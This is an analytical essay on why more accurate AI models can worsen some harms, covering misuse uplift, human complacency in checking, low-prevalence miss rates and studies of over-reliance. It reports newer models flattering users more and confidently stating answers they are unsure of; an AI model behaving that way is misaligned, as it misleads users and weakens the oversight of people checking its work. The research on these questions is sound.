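# When making an AI model more accurate makes some harms worse

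## What counts as an error, and how an error can prevent harm

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make things up and present them as fact. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that in 2026 the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The quotations misled readers, but anyone who tried to trace one would find out that nobody had checked it.

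Developers are right to treat such errors as defects for most purposes, but some errors can prevent greater harm. An intruder can't log in with a password that a model has made up. Hackers ran into this problem during a 2025 espionage campaign, when their AI model fabricated credentials. A user who catches a chatbot in an obvious mistake may also read the rest of its answer more carefully. If a better model stops making these errors, people lose whatever protection the errors gave.

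In *Beyond Accuracy*, the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe a closely related problem. They call it the "accuracy paradox" when trying to reduce false output by raising accuracy makes existing harms worse or creates new ones. One of their main worries is misplaced trust, because users question a model less the more it resembles an authority. They want regulators to stop treating accuracy as enough, though they don't want developers to stop improving it. Deliberate misuse raises a further problem, because the harm then comes from the model working well.

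### Errors, fabrications and friction

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's statements or actions that are correct. Anything incorrect is an error. A *hallucination*, also called a fabrication, is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact, but many errors are not hallucinations. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable. Recurring mistakes included presenting old figures as current and presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. The model did not invent these statements, because they are true of another time or place.

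Li and colleagues extend the word "hallucination" much further, to cover flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. These are real faults, but they are hard to count and therefore hard to include in calculations about error rates.

*Friction* is any cost, delay or warning sign that makes a harmful act harder or misplaced trust less likely. A door lock and a wrong password are both friction. Errors create friction that no one designed or promised to keep.

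### Truer, smoother, more dependable

A "better" model may be one whose statements are more often true, one that writes better, or one that completes its tasks with fewer failures. New models often improve in several of these ways at once, which makes the improvements easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly, and that the models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Neither fact shows whether the models' statements are true more often.

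*Fluency* is how natural and polished an output is, whether or not it is true. A court filing can be beautifully written and cite cases that never happened. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that these systems produce plausibility rather than truth, because their makers optimise for things like speed and user satisfaction. A confident tone can also be misleading. When testing Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Improving fluency alone leaves just as many errors and removes some of the signs that might have helped a reader spot them.

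*Reliability* is how consistently a model completes tasks correctly, including tasks with many steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured it with 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones. For one prompt, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but on average they got all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for 92.4% of families (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

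Those prompts don't represent ordinary use. A seed question could enter the test only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. But all five top models could solve something in every family when they had several chances, so at least part of what they lacked was consistency. Consistency matters a great deal when a model carries out a long job unattended, whether legitimate or criminal, but it isn't needed to write a convincing email.

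### Ways to fabricate less

Suppose someone asks a model for a router's factory password. The model can give the right one, admit that it doesn't know, or invent one. An owner locked out of the router would rank those replies in that order, from best to worst, and so would an intruder trying to get into someone else's router. An invented password wastes either person's time, and it may hinder the intruder more, since a few failed logins can lock the device or alert its owner. Anyone who wants to keep intruders out therefore has to reverse the ranking and put the invented password first.

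Developers can reduce fabrication by giving a model more knowledge. A model that would have invented a password then gives the correct one, whether the owner or an intruder asks for it.

They can also let the model look things up. *HalluHard (2026)* tests models on 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. How much search helps a misuser depends on *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other available resources. The intruder could already have found a password on a public web page, so getting it from the model saves only a few minutes, but the uplift could be considerable for a job that needs hundreds of scattered facts.

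The remaining way is to have the model abstain by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. (This is different from a refusal on safety grounds, where the model may know the answer.) *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification (2026)* includes a small test of this on older models. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped fabricating altogether on a set of 50 questions, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Conversely, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

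When a model abstains instead of guessing, honest users and misusers alike get fewer correct answers and fewer false ones. An intruder who asks for a router's password doesn't get it, which protects the router, but also isn't misled by a wrong one. Abstention also makes the model's remaining answers more valuable to the intruder, because someone who knows that the model abstains rather than guesses has less reason to test each answer before acting on it.

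### How often models are wrong now

Published hallucination rates for 2026 run from about 4% to about 60%, and much of that spread comes from what the tests count.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, which the models had to answer from memory. The net score runs from −100 to 100, adding points for correct answers, deducting them for incorrect ones and ignoring declined questions. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models did so because they fabricated less, and those of OpenAI and xAI because they knew more. The firm has since dropped the questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on its December 2026 leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

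The leaderboard's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not get right. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, the highest figure of any model. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declines or half-answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21), although it is wrong on only about one question in eight.

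Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that no other model that gets at least 45% of the questions right has a lower rate. Since Gemini 4 Carbon gets at least 45% right, it gives wrong answers to at most a little over 2 in every 100 questions. When it does answer, it is therefore right about 95% of the time or more, compared with roughly 87% for Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. None of these questions comes from an attacker, but the pattern would carry over to misuse. Fable 5.2 would give a misuser more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon would, and also more wrong ones.

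Other tests count the unsupported statements in a model's summary of a document. On Vectara's test, GPT-5.5 scored 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.0% in May 2026, according to CodingFleet, a company that offers access to such models. Opus 4.7 ranked second on AA-Omniscience at the time, so a model can evidently be good at answering from memory and less good at sticking to a text.

Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague took 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published from 2022 to 2025 and tried the original prompts on twenty models, the newest from late 2026. The newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, but they tend to agree with the user more than older models did, as Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, an article in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

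### Two accounts of harm

Errors do their damage by accident when somebody acts on a wrong answer in good faith. The expected harm is then a product of four things:

*accident harm = number of uses × error rate × miss rate × cost per missed error*

The *miss rate* is the share of a model's errors that a human checker fails to notice, and the *catch rate* is the share that the checker notices. If a model is used a million times, with an error rate of 5%, a miss rate of 20% and a cost of $100 for each missed error, there will be 10,000 missed errors and $1 million of harm. Halving the error rate halves the harm if the number of uses, the miss rate and the cost of each missed error stay the same.

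People may check a model's output less when they seldom find anything wrong, which raises the miss rate. Part of that rise would be *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong and the user could have checked it. People also use a better model more often, and for more important tasks. Court filings show how much the number of uses can matter. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, though models became less likely to invent references over much the same period. Some of those filings surely came from older models, and people now look harder for fakes, but more lawyers using models would by itself raise the count.

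The formula also implicitly assumes that a very harmful error is as easy to miss as a typical one. If the most harmful errors are the hardest to see, the true harm is larger than the product of the averages. Removing the obvious, less harmful errors would then reduce the error rate much more than the harm.

Misuse needs a different formula, because the person at the keyboard is trying to cause the harm:

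*misuse harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

The error rate doesn't appear in the misuse formula, but it affects the chance of success. A wrong step in a plan may be a *critical failure*, a mistake that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Removing such mistakes raises the chance of success and perhaps also the number of attempts, since people are more inclined to try what they have seen work. An error therefore contributes to harm in the accident formula but helps prevent it in the misuse formula.

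The second sign is less dependable than the first. People who misuse a model also check their work, and an expert who notices a wrong step loses only an afternoon, while a novice who misses it fails entirely. Errors therefore protect best against people who can't recognise them. Some errors add to the damage, as when faulty malware destroys files that its author meant to hold for ransom.

*Total risk* is the expected harm from all causes combined, so it changes by the harm added minus the harm prevented. In the earlier example of a million uses, halving the error rate saved $500,000. Suppose the same model also serves 100 attempted attacks, each of which would do $100,000 of damage, and 2% of them succeed, for an expected $200,000 of misuse harm. If the more accurate model raises the success rate to 6%, misuse harm goes up by $400,000 and total risk still falls. At 7% the two changes cancel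 out, and at 8% total risk rises. These figures are made up, but any real estimate also has to find the success rate at which the added misuse harm equals the savings from fewer errors.

The gains and losses also affect different people. Fewer accidents mostly benefit those who use models and the people they serve, while successful attacks harm others, such as a hospital whose staff may never have opened a chatbot. A developer can try to keep the gains without the losses by adding safeguards. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model as Fable, with strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, for organisations that apply for access. Where safeguards fail or are missing, the question is which harms rise as a model becomes more accurate, who suffers them, and whether the increase outweighs the reduction in other harms.

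## Why people check less as errors become rarer

As errors become rarer, people often catch a smaller share of them. People supervising a reliable machine watch it less closely, and people searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. This loss of attention can do more harm than the model's greater accuracy prevents, but only if people were checking well to begin with.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

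The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of automated industrial systems give routine control to computers and leave a human operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator's main job is then to watch a system that nearly always works, and people are bad at this. In a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, Bainbridge draws on vigilance experiments from as early as 1950. She writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention to a source of information on which very little happens.

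Taking over from the machine is hard too. Operators learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and automation takes away much of that practice. Yet Bainbridge concluded that an operator who must deal with unusual situations needs more skill than before.

Researchers call the lapse in monitoring *complacency*. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards it, most definitions describe someone who monitors an automated system less often than they should and performs worse as a result. By this definition, people aren't complacent merely because they check a good system less often than a bad one. For example, a driver can sensibly check a reliable fuel gauge once an hour.

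*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Most people who use a language model at work are in this situation, since they usually turn to it to free up time for something else. Researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices.

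The machine's reliability also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they detected fewer than people who did the work by hand. So people paid less attention once a machine took over, and less still when the machine was more reliable. Operators of systems that fail only once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of any failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

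### Missing what rarely appears

Baggage screeners and radiologists have a similar problem, because most of the images they inspect contain nothing to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, and it appears in much simpler tasks, such as looking for a letter T among many Ls.

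When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people sometimes miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The same paper cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners.

Searchers who rarely see a target also raise fewer false alarms, so they aren't simply getting sloppier. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual explanation, that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. In some experiments, people also answer "absent" out of habit before they have finished looking.

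These experiments can isolate the effect of rarity better than most studies of AI because they can change how often a target appears without changing the target itself. When a developer improves a model, the remaining errors may become subtler as well as rarer. However, a baggage screener knows what a knife looks like and is paid to look for one, while someone reading a chatbot's answer may not be looking for errors at all.

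### When fewer errors do more harm

If the cost of a missed error stays the same, accident harm per task is proportional to the error rate times the miss rate. When a better model lowers the first and raises the second, harm per task rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks:

*new miss rate ÷ old miss rate > old error rate ÷ new error rate*

Two hypothetical offices switch to the same better model, which makes errors in 2% of tasks instead of 10%. People in one office caught a larger share of the old model's errors than people in the other, but after the switch people in both check less carefully, until they catch only 30% of the errors.

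| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% → 2% | 10% → 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% → 30% | 90% → 30% |
| Miss rate | 20% → 70% | 10% → 70% |
| Tasks with a missed error | 2.0% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Errors become five times rarer in both offices. Office A's miss rate grows by a factor of 3.5, so fewer errors get through than before. Office B used to check more carefully than Office A, but its miss rate grows by a factor of seven, so more errors get through and the better model does more harm.

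Even if everyone stops checking, the missed errors can't outnumber the errors the model makes, so harm per task must fall once the new error rate is below the old rate of *missed* errors. That rate was 2.0% for Office A, so a model that is wrong 2% of the time couldn't have made things worse there, however little the staff checked. Office B would need a model that is wrong less than 1% of the time to be sure of an improvement.

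Harm per task must fall, even if people stop checking, whenever the error rate drops by a larger percentage than the old catch rate. Someone who caught 40% of errors is therefore safer after any cut of more than 40%, while someone who caught 99% needs a cut of more than 99% to be sure. Checking less can therefore increase harm far more for the second person.

This limit still holds when errors become subtler, because the miss rate rises but can't exceed 1. It doesn't account for people using the model for more tasks or more important ones, or for missed errors becoming more harmful. It also concerns averages, which can hide a loss for some people. Fewer errors were missed in Office A, but if a customer's file did contain an error, the chance that someone would catch it fell from 80% to 30%.

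When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's experiment, the volunteers' miss rate rose four-fold, so they missed 92% fewer targets per image. A real screener would let through far fewer weapons if weapons were rarer, even though each one would be more likely to get through.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of those rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarest items (73% against 8%).

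Suppose an item that used to appear in 1% of bags now appears in 0.15%, and players' miss rate rises accordingly. Out of 10,000 bags, they would have missed 8 such items before and would miss about 11 now. At 0.1%, they would miss about 7. This is a rough illustration, because both miss rates are averages over many items, and the rare items may also have been harder to see. But it suggests that people can miss more of an item after it becomes rarer. Mitroff thinks players adjusted their search to how often each item appeared and gave the rarest ones low priority. A reader who has learned to look for a model's common mistakes might likewise overlook a kind that it has almost stopped making.

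### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model in which it can be reasonable to stop checking, even for someone who isn't tired or distracted. A recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either rely on it or work to find the right answer. The recruiter does that work only when the risk of being wrong without it outweighs the effort.

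For example, suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, a wrong one is worth 0, and the effort of checking takes away 0.1. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks every candidate, always decides correctly and ends up with 0.9. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the recruiter accepts its advice without checking and ends up with 0.95 on average. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate AI, but 5% of the decisions are now wrong when none were before, and the candidates who are wrongly turned down had no say in whether the recruiter checked.

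Decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and when it is flawless, but they are worse in between. This result depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. Under that assumption, the miss rate can rise from 0 to 1, and no improvement in the AI short of perfection makes up for that. Real checkers start with a miss rate above 0, so a large enough improvement does help them.

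To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that needed good maths. The applications drew on an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's maths ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a flawless AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The AIs were algorithms that predicted maths ability, not chatbots. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted.

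The recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI and 20 for those with none. The difference is large and statistically clear, although the groups opened nearly the same number of sections per application. Recruiters with the 75% AI also followed its advice less often, 53% of the time compared with 74% for those with the 85% AI.

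It is much less clear that the recruiters with the less accurate AI made better decisions. They were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate and 72.3% for those without AI. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's headline result comes from a ten-point score that also counts the recruiters' confidence. On that score, the group with the less accurate AI did better, but only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage.

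Dell'Acqua doesn't report how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught, but the number can be roughly estimated from the averages, because in a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the AI's advice gives the right answer only when the advice is wrong. With the 75% accurate AI, recruiters must have rejected about 24 of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100, and about 23 of the 75 right ones. With the 85% accurate AI, they rejected about 8 of the 15 wrong ones and 18 of the 85 right ones. By this estimate, recruiters let through about 7 errors per 100 applications with the better AI, compared with about 1 with the other, because the share of errors they missed grew roughly nine-fold while the number of errors the AI made fell by less than half.

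A catch rate of 95% is suspiciously high for people who get only 72% right unaided, so these figures may be unreliable. Still, they show how the overall results could be so similar. Recruiters with the better AI missed more of its errors but also rejected less of its good advice, and these two effects nearly cancelled out. Counting only missed errors leaves out the second effect, which is a benefit of checking less.

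Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead from the same numbers that the recruiters reduced accuracy by intervening, because the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording alone might have changed how people behaved. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time and effort.

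### Judging questions that the model gets wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measures something close to a catch rate for current models. Sampura Research led the study, which also involved Stanford University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items that matter for supervising AI. For example, people judged whether a model was being deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They worked either alone or with help from a model, and the researchers took the most common answer of three people as the group's answer.

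One kind of help showed people up to three answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions Sonnet got wrong, groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. The other kind split each question into smaller parts and used Gemini to fill in most of them. On questions Gemini got wrong, this help lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions the models got right, the first kind of help raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and the second by 11.5.

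Overall accuracy therefore barely moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. These averages don't show that people had become much worse at correcting the model. Groups with help also did worse on a task relevant to safety. They judged 81.2% and 84.9% of a set of unsafe plans correctly, compared with 89.7% for groups without help.

The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% doesn't exactly measure a drop in the share of errors that people noticed, because the unaided groups answered the questions without seeing the model's answers. For the aided groups, Shi and colleagues used a model's answer in a separate test to decide whether it was wrong, and that answer wasn't always the advice people saw. The models that helped people also had no web search, while in the separate test they could use it on two of the eight sets of questions. The researchers describe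 the comparison as observational and don't claim that the help caused the difference.

The study also did not vary the model's accuracy. It deliberately used tasks that are difficult for models, and Sonnet was wrong on about a third of them. Even if the help caused the whole increase in the miss rate, from 63.3% to 79.4%, that is a factor of only about 1.25. A model with a fifth fewer errors would offset that increase.

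*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found no such loss. It gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and didn't change significantly where they were wrong. People gained mostly by adopting good suggestions and got no better at rejecting bad ones.

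People sometimes notice an error but don't act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts reviewed the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, slightly more than the 17% where the AI was right. An error that is noticed but left in place does as much harm as an unnoticed one, so the catch rate can overstate how much protection the review gives.

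But AI help doesn't always make people's judgement worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases. People who used it made 62% fewer errors when judging whether the balance owed met the legal requirement, and 48% fewer for the debtor's address. They also worked 24% to 34% faster. They raised fewer false alarms, with no sign that they missed more real problems. Like the studies by Shi and Xu, this one compared having AI help with having none, so it can't show whether people would check less if the tool improved.

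### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

Before people can check an answer, they have to consider that they might not know enough to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, so that sensible trust in an accurate model could not explain the results.

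In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had prepared beforehand, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Three further experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

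| How the experiment worked | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once, advice on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Payment repeated before each question, advice on request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Payment repeated before each question, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Money had little effect when the researchers mentioned it only at the start. When they reminded people before every question, those with access to AI declined a little more often, but far less often than those without it. Money did make them rely on the advice less. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI got 27% or 28% right whether or not money was at stake, so incentives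 recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

The advice also made people much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although people with AI were right only about a third as often as those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had advice and whether money was at stake, but the advice was wrong throughout. Their experiments therefore can't show that a more accurate model makes people less willing to admit ignorance. If anything, they show that people need little reason to defer, since participants deferred to a model that was almost always wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Accepting every answer from one of those models would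 have led to far fewer mistakes than accepting every answer from the model in the experiment.

### Whether people can tell how accurate a model is

The usual explanation of complacency assumes that people notice how often a machine fails and adjust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying an assistant's accuracy. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability on their own, then discussed five of them with the assistant, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth measured how much participants still relied on it.

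When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, how much they relied on the assistant depended on its record. They sided with the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and with the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Trust tended to be high from the start, rather than growing as the assistant proved itself, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

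People who never find out which answers were wrong can't tell that errors have become rarer, so the change can't make them complacent. They already miss a large share of errors, and that share should stay about the same, so each error the developer removes is almost entirely a gain. The complacency Bainbridge described is more likely among people who see the results of their decisions, as a programmer does when code fails to run. Those people will also learn sooner if a model is bad.

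The experiment can't establish how people respond to the improvements developers are making now. A change from always wrong to always right is much easier to notice than a change from 95% to 99% accuracy, and five conversations may be too few for anyone to become complacent. Dell'Acqua's recruiters faced a more realistic difference in accuracy, but they had been told about it in advance, and it had little effect on how often they were right. Both experiments vary accuracy itself, unlike most research on over-reliance.

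### Does accuracy breed too much trust?

Li and colleagues' "accuracy paradox" rests partly on the worry that more accurate models strengthen blind trust and so weaken essential checks. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue similarly and call the problem "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent reason to. Repeated good experiences increase reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again. Both papers are arguments about how people and institutions are likely to behave, and neither presents new data.

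The evidence above, especially Dell'Acqua's figures on time and the older research on automation, gives some support to the claim about trust, but it doesn't follow that harm increases. Suppose someone catches 90% of the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, so that 1 answer in 100 contains a missed error. If they switch to a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers and stop checking altogether, they miss 90% fewer errors, even though their trust may well be blind and the calibration debt larger than before.

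Over-trust alone can make a more accurate model cause more harm per task only if people were catching a large share of errors beforehand and the improvement is modest. Many of the people in these studies weren't catching that many. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors, so if a better model made over 44% fewer errors, they would miss fewer than before even if they stopped catching any. Web search roughly halved the hallucinations of Claude Opus 4.5 in the *HalluHard* test, which would be a large enough cut. Over-trust is a more serious threat in places with strict and effective checks, such as a hospital pharmacy where a second person reviews every dose. If the pharmacy adopts a somewhat better model and lets the review lapse, patients could easily end up worse off.

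The limit on missed errors doesn't affect Kasneci and Kasneci's strongest point, which is that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale, while a system that seems competent can become part of everyday work. The harm can then grow even if each use is safer, because people use the system far more. Incident reports are consistent with this but can't prove it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number of incidents involving over-reliance rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total throughout the decade. The figures don't include how many times people used AI without incident, so they can't show whether the rise came from more use or less checking.

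Missed errors may also become harder to fix. The operators Bainbridge described could lose the skill to recover from a failure as well as the habit of looking for one. If a model has done a company's accounts for five years and nobody there remembers how to do them by hand, a mistake that once took an afternoon to fix could take weeks.

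## Why the errors that remain are harder to notice

Even a checker who never gets tired or bored can catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves. Developers tend to fix obvious errors first, so a larger share of the remaining ones are subtle. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Fixing obvious errors lowers the share that the checker catches but doesn't by itself increase the number missed. Making wrong answers more convincing can increase that number.

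### Obvious errors go first

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a month. Eighty are obvious, such as a total that doesn't add up, and a checker catches 90% of those. Twenty are subtle, such as a wrong but plausible date, and the checker catches 20% of those. The developer then fixes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 28 | −72% |
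| Errors caught | 76 | about 11 | −85% |
| Errors missed | 24 | about 17 | −30% |

The catch rate falls from 76% to 40%, although the checker is as good as before at spotting each kind of error. A manager who looked only at the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the checker had stopped paying attention. A manager who counted only the caught errors would think the model had improved by 85%, when the number of errors getting through had fallen by just 30%.

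This selection effect can make an improvement worth much less than it seems. If a missed obvious error costs $10 and a missed subtle one costs $1,000, the total cost of missed errors falls from $16,080 to $16,008, less than half a percent. The effect can't increase the number of missed errors, though, because fixing one error doesn't normally make another harder to see.

Harm can even rise if the obvious errors also served as warnings. Suppose 10 of the 20 subtle errors used to appear in documents where the checker had already noticed an obvious one. The checker read those documents more carefully and caught 60% of their subtle errors, compared with 20% in other documents, so 12 subtle errors got through. Once the developer has fixed most of the obvious errors, only one subtle error appears in a document with a noticed obvious one, and between 15 and 16 get through. The total number of errors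 that get through, obvious and subtle, falls from 20 to about 16, but total harm rises if a subtle error does more than twice as much harm as an obvious one. These figures are invented, and the size of any real warning effect is unclear. The experiment by Jones and colleagues makes such an effect plausible, because people relied less on an assistant once they had seen evidence of its mistakes.

Fake references are probably an example of selection, because anyone can search for a cited work and find that it doesn't exist. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, a far lower share than in earlier studies. However, the questions in that study concerned scientific topics with a broad consensus. Fake references had also almost vanished in Queen's test of old quirks, while flattery, which is much harder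 to notice, had increased.

Some errors are invisible to nearly everyone. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and it replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poetry workshops about environmental change, as Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. It didn't look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth noticed only because he was one of the paper's two authors. The summary was well written, and he points out that a precise figure makes a sentence feel as if someone has checked it.

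However, developers don't always fix obvious errors first. A model that can look up a date will get it right whether or not a reader would have noticed the mistake. Automated tests also find errors that people overlook, as long as someone knows the right answer. The tendency to fix obvious errors first should be strongest where developers learn about errors mainly from users' complaints.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

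When a model produces nonsense or doesn't answer, anyone can see that it has failed. Early language models often failed this way. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined what replaced those failures. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The researchers gave the models each task in 15 wordings and sorted the responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and non-answers.

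Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But the instruction-trained models also avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided one. Instruction-trained models gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had failed to answer.

Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and gives no usable answer to the other 50. A new model answers 60 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and gives no usable answer to 5. A test that counts only correct answers would show a big improvement. But only 63% of the new model's answers are right, compared with 80% of the old model's. If users miss 30% of the wrong answers, the number they miss rises from 3 to 10 or 11.

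Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' outputs were correct. People seldom accepted wrong answers to easy sums and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, they reliably caught errors at very few levels of difficulty. They often accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognized as hard. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might have done better.

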